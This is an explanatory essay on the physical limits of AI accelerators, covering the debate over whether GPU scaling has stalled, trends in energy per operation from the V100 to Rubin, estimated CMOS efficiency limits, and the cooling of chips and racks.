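*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, March 2026) is a roadmap by thirty researchers, some of them from NVIDIA, Google, AMD and OpenAI. It argues that power and heat already cap AI performance, and that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. Yet it aims to make AI training and inference (running trained models) 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. At the best supercomputers' rate of one doubling every 2.29 years, efficiency would improve about 20-fold in that time. The roadmap relies on better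 models and software for part of the difference, so meeting its goal wouldn't show that chips alone could improve that fast.

The strongest prediction comes from Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for running AI models with low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he wrote that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". He measures improvement by performance per cost, which he believes peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that chipmakers could add only once, such as HBM, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He argues that any further change of number format will trade memory use against computing speed.

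Dettmers also thinks data supply is the real constraint on a chip. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but improve data movement much less, so a chipmaker could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic capacity and no way to supply it with data. He expected improvements to racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027, and gave the scaling of AI models one or two more years. He argues that steady gains from scaling need exponentially more computation, and that better GPUs used to offset most of the added cost. This wall is largely financial, although he expects it to become physical soon.

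Dan Fu, who leads research on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He adds that existing models were trained on older hardware, so clusters of more than 100,000 newer GPUs had yet to show their effect. The two men debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026.

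Much of what Dettmers and Fu say is compatible, because Dettmers is talking about what the next GPU will offer for its price, and Fu about how much useful work people can get from GPUs they already have. Going from 20% to full use would multiply training throughput by five, but only once. It would also make the chips switch more of their circuits and draw more power, so a chip near its power limit might not reach the fivefold gain.

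Dettmers's claim about performance per cost is a separate matter. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, an undated paper by Maryam Cope for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an Epoch AI finding that GPU operations per second per dollar double about every 2.46 years. That trend covers hundreds of GPUs, so it doesn't establish what happened after 2018.

Cope is concerned with total compute. Under her "Watt's Law", AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. She quotes a 2024 warning from ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability". Much of her concern is the electricity supply, which could hold back AI even if chips and racks did not overheat.

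Others accept that the old scaling rules have ended but doubt that chip designers are stuck. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, also undated, argues that there are as many opportunities as before for much faster chips that use less power, though designing them has become more complicated. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), an essay by the founder of a GPU computing centre at Berkeley Lab, accepts that every technology hits a wall but says that "Constraints don't end progress." The founder saw GPUs go from a niche gaming product in 2007 to the standard hardware of scientific computing, and expects limits on AI scaling to push people towards more efficient designs in the same way.

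## Energy per operation in AI chips and how far it can still fall

A chip's speed equals its power divided by the energy it uses per operation. That energy includes everything the chip uses power for, including leakage and moving data. An H100 running at its full 700 watts and using 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation does 10¹⁵ operations per second. If power stays at 700 watts, its successor can double that speed only by halving the energy per operation.

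### A chip at its power limit

*Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* shows power limiting throughput on Tenstorrent's Wormhole accelerator, which has 64 cores, a nominal clock of 1 gigahertz and a power limit of 85 watts. Each active core did the same amount of matrix multiplication as the number of active cores increased. At full precision, the chip reached 85 watts with 32 cores active. With all 64 active, its clock slowed to 57% of nominal, and throughput levelled off at about 31 trillion operations per second, roughly half of what perfect scaling would give. Twice as many cores at 57% of the clock speed provide only 1.14 times as many core cycles per second.

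The researchers also tried a less precise setting, which passes the numbers through the multiplier once instead of several times. At that setting, the clock fell only to 86%, and the chip reached about 60 trillion operations per second. Dividing 85 watts by each speed gives 2.7 picojoules per operation at full precision and 1.4 at the lower setting, so halving the energy per operation roughly doubled the speed at the same power.

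Saving energy on data movement also raises throughput. When pairs of neighbouring cores on the H100 shared incoming data instead of each loading its own copy, throughput rose by 1.5 to 3%. The arithmetic units were no busier, but the chip used the saved power to run at a higher clock speed.

Tenstorrent chose the 85-watt limit, so the experiment doesn't show that a chip like this has to stop there.

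### Nine years of accelerators

The argument that power density will limit AI accelerators starts from the claim that energy per operation falls more slowly than the number of operations per chip rises. The table compares these two trends for NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, using peak speeds from Epoch AI and NVIDIA. The speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Vendors also quote "sparse" speeds, which count multiplications the chip skips.

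| GPU | Year | Power rating (W) | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 989 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Rubin, reported higher rating | 2026 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 0.58 |

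The last row uses 2,300 watts because NVIDIA may have raised Rubin's power to that level. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* attributes the figure to an unofficial source and says NVIDIA wanted Rubin to be clearly faster than a competing AMD chip that draws about 1,700 watts.

From Nvidia's V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold but operations per joule rose only 5.3-fold, so power rose sixfold. Efficiency improved by about 20% a year on average, but it didn't improve at all between the B200 and Rubin.

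But Rubin's designers concentrated on numbers with fewer bits. The next table gives trillions of dense operations per joule in three formats. The B200's 8-bit figure assumes that the chip is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, and its 4-bit figure is derived from NVIDIA's statement that Rubin is four times as fast at 4-bit training arithmetic.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
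| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | not supported |
| B200 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

At 4 bits, Rubin is 2.2 times as efficient as the B200, or 1.7 times at the higher power rating. Rubin performs 47 times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as the V100 does at 16 bits. A factor of 5.3 comes from doing 16-bit work with less energy, and a factor of 8.8 comes from switching to 4 bits.

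Each of these figures is a peak speed divided by a power rating. A chip that has to slow down to stay within its power rating, as the Wormhole did, won't reach its figure.

### Where the gains came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down the growth in single-chip speed by cause. In NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he covered the 1,000-fold gain in inference speed from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. He later extended the analysis to the B200, a gain of about 5,000-fold in 12 years. According to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a write-up of one of his lectures, he attributes most of this gain to causes other than manufacturing.

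| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work, including matrix units | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as much silicon | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Energy efficiency rose less than speed over the 12 years, about 1,250-fold, because power quadrupled. If narrower number formats and sparsity improved efficiency as much as they improved speed, they account for a factor of 64. Everything else then contributed a factor of about 20, or 28% a year.

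The manufacturing process contributed little. Several generations of smaller transistors gave the H100 a 2.5-fold gain over ten years, or about 10% a year. A single generation of Dennard scaling used to cut energy per switch by a factor of 2.8, but that depended on lowering the supply voltage.

Matrix units save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the inputs. By Dally's estimates, a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes about 1.5 picojoules, and this overhead takes 20 times as much. A matrix instruction does a whole block of multiplications, using about 110 picojoules for the arithmetic, and the overhead adds only 22% to that. Designers have now made most of this saving, and removing the remaining overhead would cut the instruction's total energy by just 18%.

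### Why narrower numbers save energy

A simple multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, as people do with digits when multiplying by hand. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 one-bit products and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so halving the width cuts the multiplier's energy to about a quarter. In estimates by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, about 3.4 times as much as the 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit one. The Next Platform, reporting on a talk by Dally, applies the same rule to the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and gets a 16-fold gain.

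Adding, storing and moving numbers also take less energy, but only in proportion to the width. Halving the width has usually about doubled a chip's overall speed. Rubin is an exception, since its 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic. Its 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic.

Halving a number's width from 4 bits to 2 cuts its possible values from 16 to four, and halving it again leaves two. Dally said he didn't expect inference to go much below 4 bits, because accuracy starts to suffer noticeably. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also finds little or no room to shrink formats further. If good models could run on single bits, the two remaining halvings would bring a gain of a factor of 4 if speed doubled each time, or 16 if energy fell with the square of the width.

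Chips can still become more efficient at 4-bit arithmetic itself. NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes a research chip that reached nearly 100 trillion operations per joule on a language model, about five times Rubin's figure. A research chip doesn't have to power stacks of HBM and fast links to 71 other GPUs, so a product would get only part of that gain.

### Epoch AI's trends

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. In October 2024, Meta's MTIA was the most efficient accelerator in 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, against 1.4 trillion for the H100. MTIA's efficiency was close to what the B200 would reach, though MTIA is a much smaller chip.

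The following April, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured whole systems and found that their energy efficiency improved by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. The power needs of the leading systems still doubled every year, because their owners added computing capacity much faster than efficiency improved.

The November 2026 update puts the efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year and the doubling time at about 2.7 years, but these rates don't agree. A gain of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means a gain of 29% a year. According to the same page, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which is a gain of roughly 32% a year over four years.

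Efficiency grew by roughly 30 to 40% a year up to the B200. Rubin is below that trend at 16 bits and either roughly on it or above it at 4 bits, depending on which power rating is right. Epoch AI also finds that the speed of individual chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If efficiency grows by 34% a year, power per chip has to rise by about 19% a year to sustain that growth in speed.

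### Tokens per megawatt

Vendors often advertise the number of tokens a system produces per megawatt rather than its energy per operation. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. NVIDIA announced in July that its Rubin rack produces roughly ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation's rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*).

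The tenfold figure is for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. Rubin's 4-bit operations per joule are only 2.2 times the B200's, so a factor of about 4.5 must come from elsewhere. Some of it probably comes from memory, since Rubin has about three times the B200's bandwidth and inference often waits for data. Number formats matter too. NVIDIA's similar tenfold projection for its eight-GPU Rubin system uses sparse 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense 4-bit arithmetic for the B200, according to a footnote in the company's data sheet.

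The gain also depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a claimed gain of 10 to 30 times on another model, with larger gains at higher speeds per user. NVIDIA credits the design of the whole system, including faster links between GPUs, warm-water cooling and hardware that smooths peaks in power use. It expects its power-management measures to allow up to 40% more GPUs within the same power allocation. That would raise tokens per megawatt without changing the energy each operation uses.

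Tokens per megawatt matters to a company with a fixed power supply and a similar workload, but the tenfold claim is poor evidence of how fast chips are improving, because so much of the gain comes from software, memory and sparsity. A simpler measure is operations per joule. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt Rubin site lists 1.4 × 10²¹ dense 4-bit operations per second, or 14 trillion per joule, compared with 19.4 trillion for the GPU alone. The site figure is lower because CPUs, networking, cooling and other equipment also use power.

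### Have designers used up the easy gains?

The computer architect and Turing Award winner John Hennessy argued in January 2026 that they largely have. He said that specialised chips took over once CPUs stopped improving, and that the first decade of this shift is nearly over.

The way chips use their silicon supports Hennessy's argument. In a modern Intel CPU core, control circuits take up 30% of the silicon and arithmetic 21%. In Google's second TPU, control takes up 2% and arithmetic 39%, so designers can't save much more by simplifying control. Hennessy also points out that peak speed is the easiest thing to increase and that efficiency has lagged behind it. He expects progress to continue, but thinks it will need new algorithms, models and chip designs as well as better manufacturing.

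Dally had already argued for optimism. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports his view that each new processor requires new inventions, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of smaller chips. He and Hennessy agree about the physics but disagree about how long the inventions will keep coming.

Dally's own list is good evidence for Hennessy's view because, as Dettmers argued, most of the factors on it are one-time gains. Rubin is some evidence for Dally's view, since its 4-bit efficiency roughly doubled in two years without a narrower format. However, its 16-bit efficiency did not improve, so part of the 4-bit gain may come from giving narrow arithmetic a larger share of the chip. That share can't keep growing for long either.

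### The limit for ordinary chips

How much is left if the inventions do keep coming? Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most 4-bit operations per joule that ordinary digital chips could ever do. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per operation = *QN* + *CLNV*²

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
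|---|---|---|
| *Q* | heat from one transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| *N* | switches per operation, each charging one wire | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C* | capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| *L* | average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| *V* | supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

Thermal noise would keep flipping a bit whose energy barrier was only Landauer's minimum, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues therefore allow 10 to a few hundred times that energy for each switch.

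The low estimate of *N*, the number of transistors that switch in each operation, is based on a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, *N* is 30. Real chips need many more transistors for control and other overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Assuming that a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, there are still about ten times as many as a simple 16-bit multiplier needs. This is why the range for *N* goes up to 3,000. Counting only the energy used for switching, the limit would then be between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

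**Wires.** Smaller transistors sit closer together, so the wires between them get shorter. But the wires' capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads since at least 2007. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold improvement, which they call optimistic.

Voltage matters a great deal because switching energy scales with its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but if its current changes tenfold for every 60 millivolts, it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues judged that too unreliable for complex circuits and set the minimum at 0.1 volts. For the wires, they give a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, although multiplying the most favourable values in the table gives about 10¹⁹.

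They leave leakage out of the final sum. With the low-leakage FinFETs they consider, 80 billion transistors would leak only about 0.01 watts, but that figure is too low for fast chips. Adding leakage equal to 30% of active power, the optimum that Horowitz and colleagues cited, would lower the limit by about a quarter.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10¹⁶. The central figure is thousands of times below what Landauer's minimum would allow for an operation of 30 switches.

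The voltage range is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Its geometric middle is about 0.24 volts, while current processes run at 0.5 volts or more. If the voltage stays at 0.6 volts and every other quantity is at the middle of its range, the limit falls by a factor of 3.6. The estimate excludes reversible, analogue and optical computing, any of which might exceed the limit.

### How much of the headroom is left

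Ho and colleagues estimated a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication should take 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, so they divided by 16 to get a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

On the same 16-bit measure, chips have since become about 1.6 times as efficient, leaving room for a further 130-fold improvement. Rubin's actual 4-bit figure, 19.4 trillion operations per joule, would have to rise 240-fold to reach the limit, or 310-fold if Rubin uses 2,300 watts. Both are more than the 207-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues estimated, so on the 4-bit measure chips haven't yet used any of it. The two results differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip 16 times as efficient, while for Rubin the factor is only 8.8.

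The next table shows how many years chips would take to reach the limit at three rates of improvement, starting from Rubin's 4-bit efficiency at 1,800 watts. The first two rates are Epoch AI's, and the third, 20%, is the average 16-bit gain from the V100 to Rubin.

| Limit (4-bit operations per joule) | Gain left | Years at 40% a year | Years at 34% | Years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10¹⁴, one standard deviation low | 48 | 12 | 13 | 21 |
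| 4.7 × 10¹⁵, central estimate | 240 | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁶, one standard deviation high | 1,200 | 21 | 24 | 39 |

On the central estimate, ordinary chips would reach their physical limit on energy per operation between about 2042 and 2056. The improvement still possible by the 16-bit measure gives dates only a few years earlier. I would not put much weight on any one of these dates, but chips look unlikely to reach the limit before the late 2030s.

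Efficiency gains could slow long before they reach a limit. Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price, so saving electricity was a weak reason to buy a more efficient chip. Buyers who can't get more power have a much stronger reason. But if designers have run out of large one-time gains and only improvements in the manufacturing process remain, at about 10% a year, chips would take 60 years to reach the central estimate of the limit. The speed of accelerators with a fixed power budget would then double about every seven and a half years.

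## Removing heat from accelerators and racks

Accelerators can also get faster by drawing more power, as long as engineers can remove the extra heat at a price buyers accept.

### From the transistor to the outside air

Transistors release their heat in a very thin layer at one face of the die. In a typical liquid-cooled accelerator, the heat then passes through several parts in turn:

- the rest of the die, which is less than a millimetre of silicon
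- a thermal interface material, a layer of solder or paste that fills the tiny gaps between the die and the lid
- the lid, a copper plate that protects the die and spreads the heat sideways
- a second layer of interface material
- the cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that coolant flows through.

The coolant in Rubin racks is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog. Pumps in a coolant distribution unit circulate the coolant past a heat exchanger, where its heat passes into a separate loop of facility water. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes how chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and cooling towers, which evaporate water, then move the heat to the outside air. Some sites use dry coolers instead, which are large outdoor radiators.

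Each part of this path has a thermal resistance, the temperature difference across it divided by the heat flowing through it, in degrees per watt. The resistances add up, so a chip's temperature is:

*T*(chip) = *T*(coolant) + *P* × *R*

*P* is the power in watts and *R* is the total resistance between the transistors and the coolant.

Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, use Rubin as the ground-based chip to compare with their satellite design. They estimate that its transistors run at 85 to 90 °C when the package draws 1,800 watts and the coolant arrives at 45 °C. The transistors are therefore 40 to 45 °C hotter than the incoming coolant, a rise of 0.022 to 0.025 °C per watt. They put the chip's throttling temperature at 105 °C.

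The table applies the higher resistance to a 1,000-watt package. Only the total comes from the estimate for Rubin, and the split between the parts is illustrative.

| Part, starting from the coolant | Resistance (°C/W) | Rise at 1,000 W (°C) | Temperature on the hot side (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plate and coolant | 0.009 | 9 | 54 |
| Second interface layer | 0.004 | 4 | 58 |
| Lid | 0.003 | 3 | 61 |
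| First interface layer | 0.005 | 5 | 66 |
| Die | 0.004 | 4 | 70 |

The 1,000-watt package runs 35 °C below the 105 °C limit. With the same cooling, a package could draw 2,400 watts before reaching that limit, or 2,700 watts at the lower thermal resistance. Tom's Hardware reported that Rubin's power rating is 2,300 watts. If so, it would run at 96 to 103 °C, and NVIDIA would probably want better cold plates or cooler water for that version.

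Measurements on the H100 suggest that the estimate for Rubin may be a little pessimistic. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) ran liquid-cooled H100s at 41 to 50 °C with facility water at 20 °C. If each chip drew its full 700 watts, the thermal resistance between chip and water was 0.03 to 0.043 °C per watt. Rubin has about twice the silicon area for heat to pass through, which would lower the resistance to between 0.014 and 0.02 °C per watt. But a GPU's temperature sensors can miss its hottest point, so these figures may be too low.

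### The Pentium 4 was about as dense as Rubin

Intel lists a 2.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 of the Prescott generation with a die of 112 square millimetres and a thermal design power of 89 watts, or 79 watts per square centimetre. Faster versions had the same die and drew more power. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Weapon* gives a rating of 103 watts for the fastest chips at Prescott's launch, and the same site's *Intel Stakes Its Vision of the PC Future with 775 Launch* gives 115 watts for the 3.6-gigahertz model that followed in mid-2004. *3.8 GHz P4-570 and E0 Stepping To End Intel's Performance Crisis*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports a similar measured figure of 104.5 watts for the 3.8-gigahertz chip under heavy load, or 93 watts per square centimetre.

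The next table divides each package's total power rating by the area of its compute dies. For Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, it uses the range of 1,000 to 1,400 watts per GPU from Walton's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*.

| Chip | Year | Power (W) | Compute silicon (cm²) | Power density (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, fastest at Prescott's launch | 2004 | 103 | 1.12 | 92 |
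| Pentium 4, 3.6 GHz | 2004 | 115 | 1.12 | 103 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 8.2 | 37 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 8.1 | 86 |
| Blackwell, lowest rating | 2024 | 1,000 | about 16 | 63 |
| Blackwell, highest rating | 2025 | 1,400 | about 16 | 88 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 | 17.2 | 105 |
| Rubin, reported higher rating | 2026 | 2,300 | 17.2 | 134 |

Rubin draws about 16 times as much power as the 3.6-gigahertz Pentium 4, almost entirely because it has about 15 times as much compute silicon area. The areas are approximate. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts Rubin's two dies at around 8 square centimetres each, which would raise its power density to about 113 watts per square centimetre.

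Silicon area accounts for less of the rise in power among accelerators. The V100 and the H100 have dies of nearly the same size, so the increase from 300 to 700 watts came from higher power density. Blackwell then doubled the silicon area, and power density fell at first. Power rose sixfold from the V100 to Rubin, with area contributing a factor of 2.1 and density a factor of 2.8.

The table also overstates the accelerators' power density, because some of their power goes to memory and other parts outside the compute dies. *ETCInfer* (Lu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPU die's share at about 80 to 85% of the board's power during heavy computing. If this holds for Rubin at 1,800 watts, its compute dies run at 84 to 89 watts per square centimetre, slightly below the fast Pentium 4s.

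A Pentium 4 had a similar power density, but a metal heat sink and a fan could cool it because it produced much less heat in total. Intel's 89-watt model had to keep the top of its package below 69.1 °C. With air at 35 °C inside the computer, its heat sink could have a resistance of up to 0.38 °C per watt. Rubin has 60 °C between its coolant and its throttling temperature, so the resistance of the whole path can be only 0.033 °C per watt. A heat sink can spread the heat from one square centimetre of silicon over a large area of fins, but 16 times the heat needs roughly 16 times the fin area and airflow, and the packages in an AI rack sit close together.

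### Hot spots and throttling

*A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026) reports that local hot spots have exceeded 1,000 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times Rubin's average. In a die 0.8 millimetres thick, every 100 watts per square centimetre flowing straight through the silicon raises the temperature by 6 or 7 °C. An entire die at 1,000 watts per square centimetre would therefore use up Rubin's 60 °C allowance in the silicon alone. Hot spots are small, so their heat spreads sideways and the rise is much lower.

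High temperatures do lasting damage. Zhou and colleagues describe layers cracking because they expand by different amounts, and atoms in metal wires drifting until the wires break.

To prevent this, a chip throttles, lowering its clock and voltage until it cools. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports throttling in Amazon's training clusters, where one GPU's clock fell 28%, from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz, as the chip warmed from 50 to 77 °C.

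In training, thousands of GPUs exchange results many times per step and wait for the slowest. If computing takes up the whole step, a single GPU running at 1.38 gigahertz makes every step about 1.4 times as long. The slowdown is smaller when the GPUs spend part of the step communicating.

Uneven cooling causes the same problem inside one server. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) measured four air-cooled servers, each with eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory). Air enters at the front and warms up before it reaches the rear GPUs, which ran up to 27% hotter and throttled. *Lit Silicon* (2025) found a smaller gap in another multi-GPU server, where the hottest GPU's temperature reading was 15.5% higher than the coolest's and clock speeds differed by about 6%.

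Software can recover part of the loss. In the H200 experiment, giving the cooler GPUs more of the model's layers raised training efficiency by 4% for Llama 3 70B but lowered it by 7% for GPT-3 175B, because its layers didn't divide as evenly and the cooler GPUs got too much work. Lu and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts when a GPU will overheat and adjusts its clock and workload beforehand. In an evaluation that combined simulation with validation experiments, it cut exposure to throttling by up to 92.9%.

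Latif and colleagues compared two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by air and the other by liquid. The air-cooled GPUs ran at 54 to 72 °C, a range twice as wide as that of the liquid-cooled ones. In a two-hour stress test at double precision, the liquid-cooled GPUs averaged 54 trillion operations per second, 17% more than the air-cooled GPUs' 46 trillion. Lower leakage may explain some of the gain, since it leaves more of a fixed power budget for switching. The liquid-cooled server also used 1 to 1.5 kilowatts less during training, partly because it had four fans instead of eight. Real training jobs sped up much less than the stress test, and the two servers had different CPUs, so 17% overestimates what a typical user would gain.

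### Air and water for a whole rack

Gwennap writes that many data centres were built to supply about 15 kilowatts per rack, enough for dozens of ordinary servers but only one server with eight H100s. A full rack of H100 servers needs 70 kilowatts. Walton puts a Blackwell rack at about 120 kilowatts, and NVIDIA rates the Vera Rubin rack at up to 227.

In 2025 NVIDIA showed a mock-up of a future rack called Kyber that would draw 600 kilowatts and have four compute dies in each package. HWCooling says NVIDIA has reportedly cancelled the four-die package, so the final rack may need less power. NVIDIA now describes Kyber as holding 144 GPUs, twice as many as the Vera Rubin rack. If the power per GPU, including its share of the rest of the rack, were the same as in the Vera Rubin rack, Kyber would draw about 450 kilowatts.

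Air or water removes heat from a rack by warming up as it flows through. The flow needed, in kilograms per second, is the rack's power divided by the product of the fluid's specific heat and its temperature rise. A kilogram of air takes 1,006 joules to warm by 1 °C. If the air warms by 15 °C, a 120-kilowatt rack needs 120,000 / (1,006 × 15), or about 8 kilograms of air per second. At an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, that is 6.6 cubic metres per second.

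Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules. Parker says the coolant enters a Rubin chip at 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. With that 10 °C rise, a 120 kW rack needs 120,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 2.9 kilograms (2.9 litres) of water per second. The actual coolant contains glycol, which lowers its specific heat, so it has to flow a few per cent faster.

| Rack | Power (kW) | Air (m³/s) | Water (litres/s) |
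|---|---|---|---|
| Older data-centre rack | 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Full rack of H100 servers | 70 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Blackwell | 120 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Vera Rubin | 227 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Kyber, as shown in 2025 | 600 | 33 | 14 |

The front of a rack measures about 1.3 square metres. To cool the Blackwell rack, air would have to blow through that whole area at 5 metres per second. The 600-kilowatt rack would need air at 25 metres per second, the speed of a storm-force wind, but enough water to cool it would fit through a pipe 10 centimetres wide at 2 metres per second. Air cooling therefore reaches a practical limit at around 100 kilowatts per rack, while water cooling is still well below its limit at 600.

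### What warm water gains and gives up

NVIDIA's design supplies Rubin racks with coolant at 45 °C. The coolant distribution units transfer the racks' heat to facility water, which must arrive 4 °C cooler than the coolant supply, at 41 °C. Dry coolers can produce water at that temperature without refrigeration whenever the outside air is cool enough.

NVIDIA estimates that running at 45 °C instead of 35 °C frees enough electricity for up to 10% more Rubin racks within the same power budget. According to Parker, a site with ordinary cooling towers evaporates about 2.6 million gallons of water (10 million litres) per megawatt each year, while a closed loop with dry coolers uses almost none. These figures come from the seller and assume a favourable climate. An NVIDIA engineer says some places might still need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year, and Parker concedes that a data centre is harder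 to cool in Phoenix than in the Scottish Highlands.

Warmer coolant, however, reduces the chip's temperature margin. With coolant at 20 °C, as in the experiment by Latif and colleagues, Rubin could get 85 °C hotter than the coolant before throttling. At 45 °C, it can get only 60 °C hotter, so its maximum power with the same cold plate is 29% lower. Parker says that Rubin still performs fully with coolant at 45 °C, which fits an estimated chip temperature of 85 to 90 °C at 1,800 watts.

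Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin could take coolant up to about 60 °C without slowing down. They also estimate that a version of the chip designed for 60 °C coolant would use 29% more energy per token than at 45 °C, because hotter transistors leak more and need higher threshold and supply voltages. They extrapolated this from Rubin's published operating point, and nobody has measured it.

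### Better ways to cool a chip

*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) describes the cold-plate arrangement, known as direct-to-chip cooling, as the industry standard for dense AI racks. Cold plates can still be improved with narrower channels, which bring more coolant into contact with metal but require pumps to push harder. Designers can also put more of the channels over the hottest circuits. In *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (Liu, 2026), an algorithm does this for the GB200, a module that combines Blackwell GPUs with a CPU. It repeatedly simulates the temperatures and grows channels towards the hot regions. This made the hot spots milder, though the result was shown only in simulation.

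**Two-phase cooling** lets the coolant boil. Warming a kilogram of water by 10 °C takes 42 kilojoules, while boiling it away takes about 2,260, so a small flow can absorb a lot of heat at a nearly constant temperature. A vapour chamber is a sealed, flat box that cools this way. Liquid boils over the hot chip, the vapour condenses on the cooler parts of the box, and a porous wick draws the liquid back. Gaalema and colleagues cite laboratory results above 700 watts per square centimetre. Above a limit called the critical heat flux, vapour covers the surface faster than liquid can return, and the temperature rises sharply because vapour conducts heat poorly.

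Immersion cooling puts the whole server in a bath of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. In the simpler version the liquid doesn't boil, and in the two-phase version it boils directly on the chips. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), two-phase immersion needs almost no pumping power, so cooling and other overheads can add as little as 1% to a site's electricity use. But these liquids boil away far more easily than water. On a plain surface, they typically reach their critical heat flux at only 15 to 20 watts per square centimetre, so a hot chip needs a heat spreader or a textured surface.

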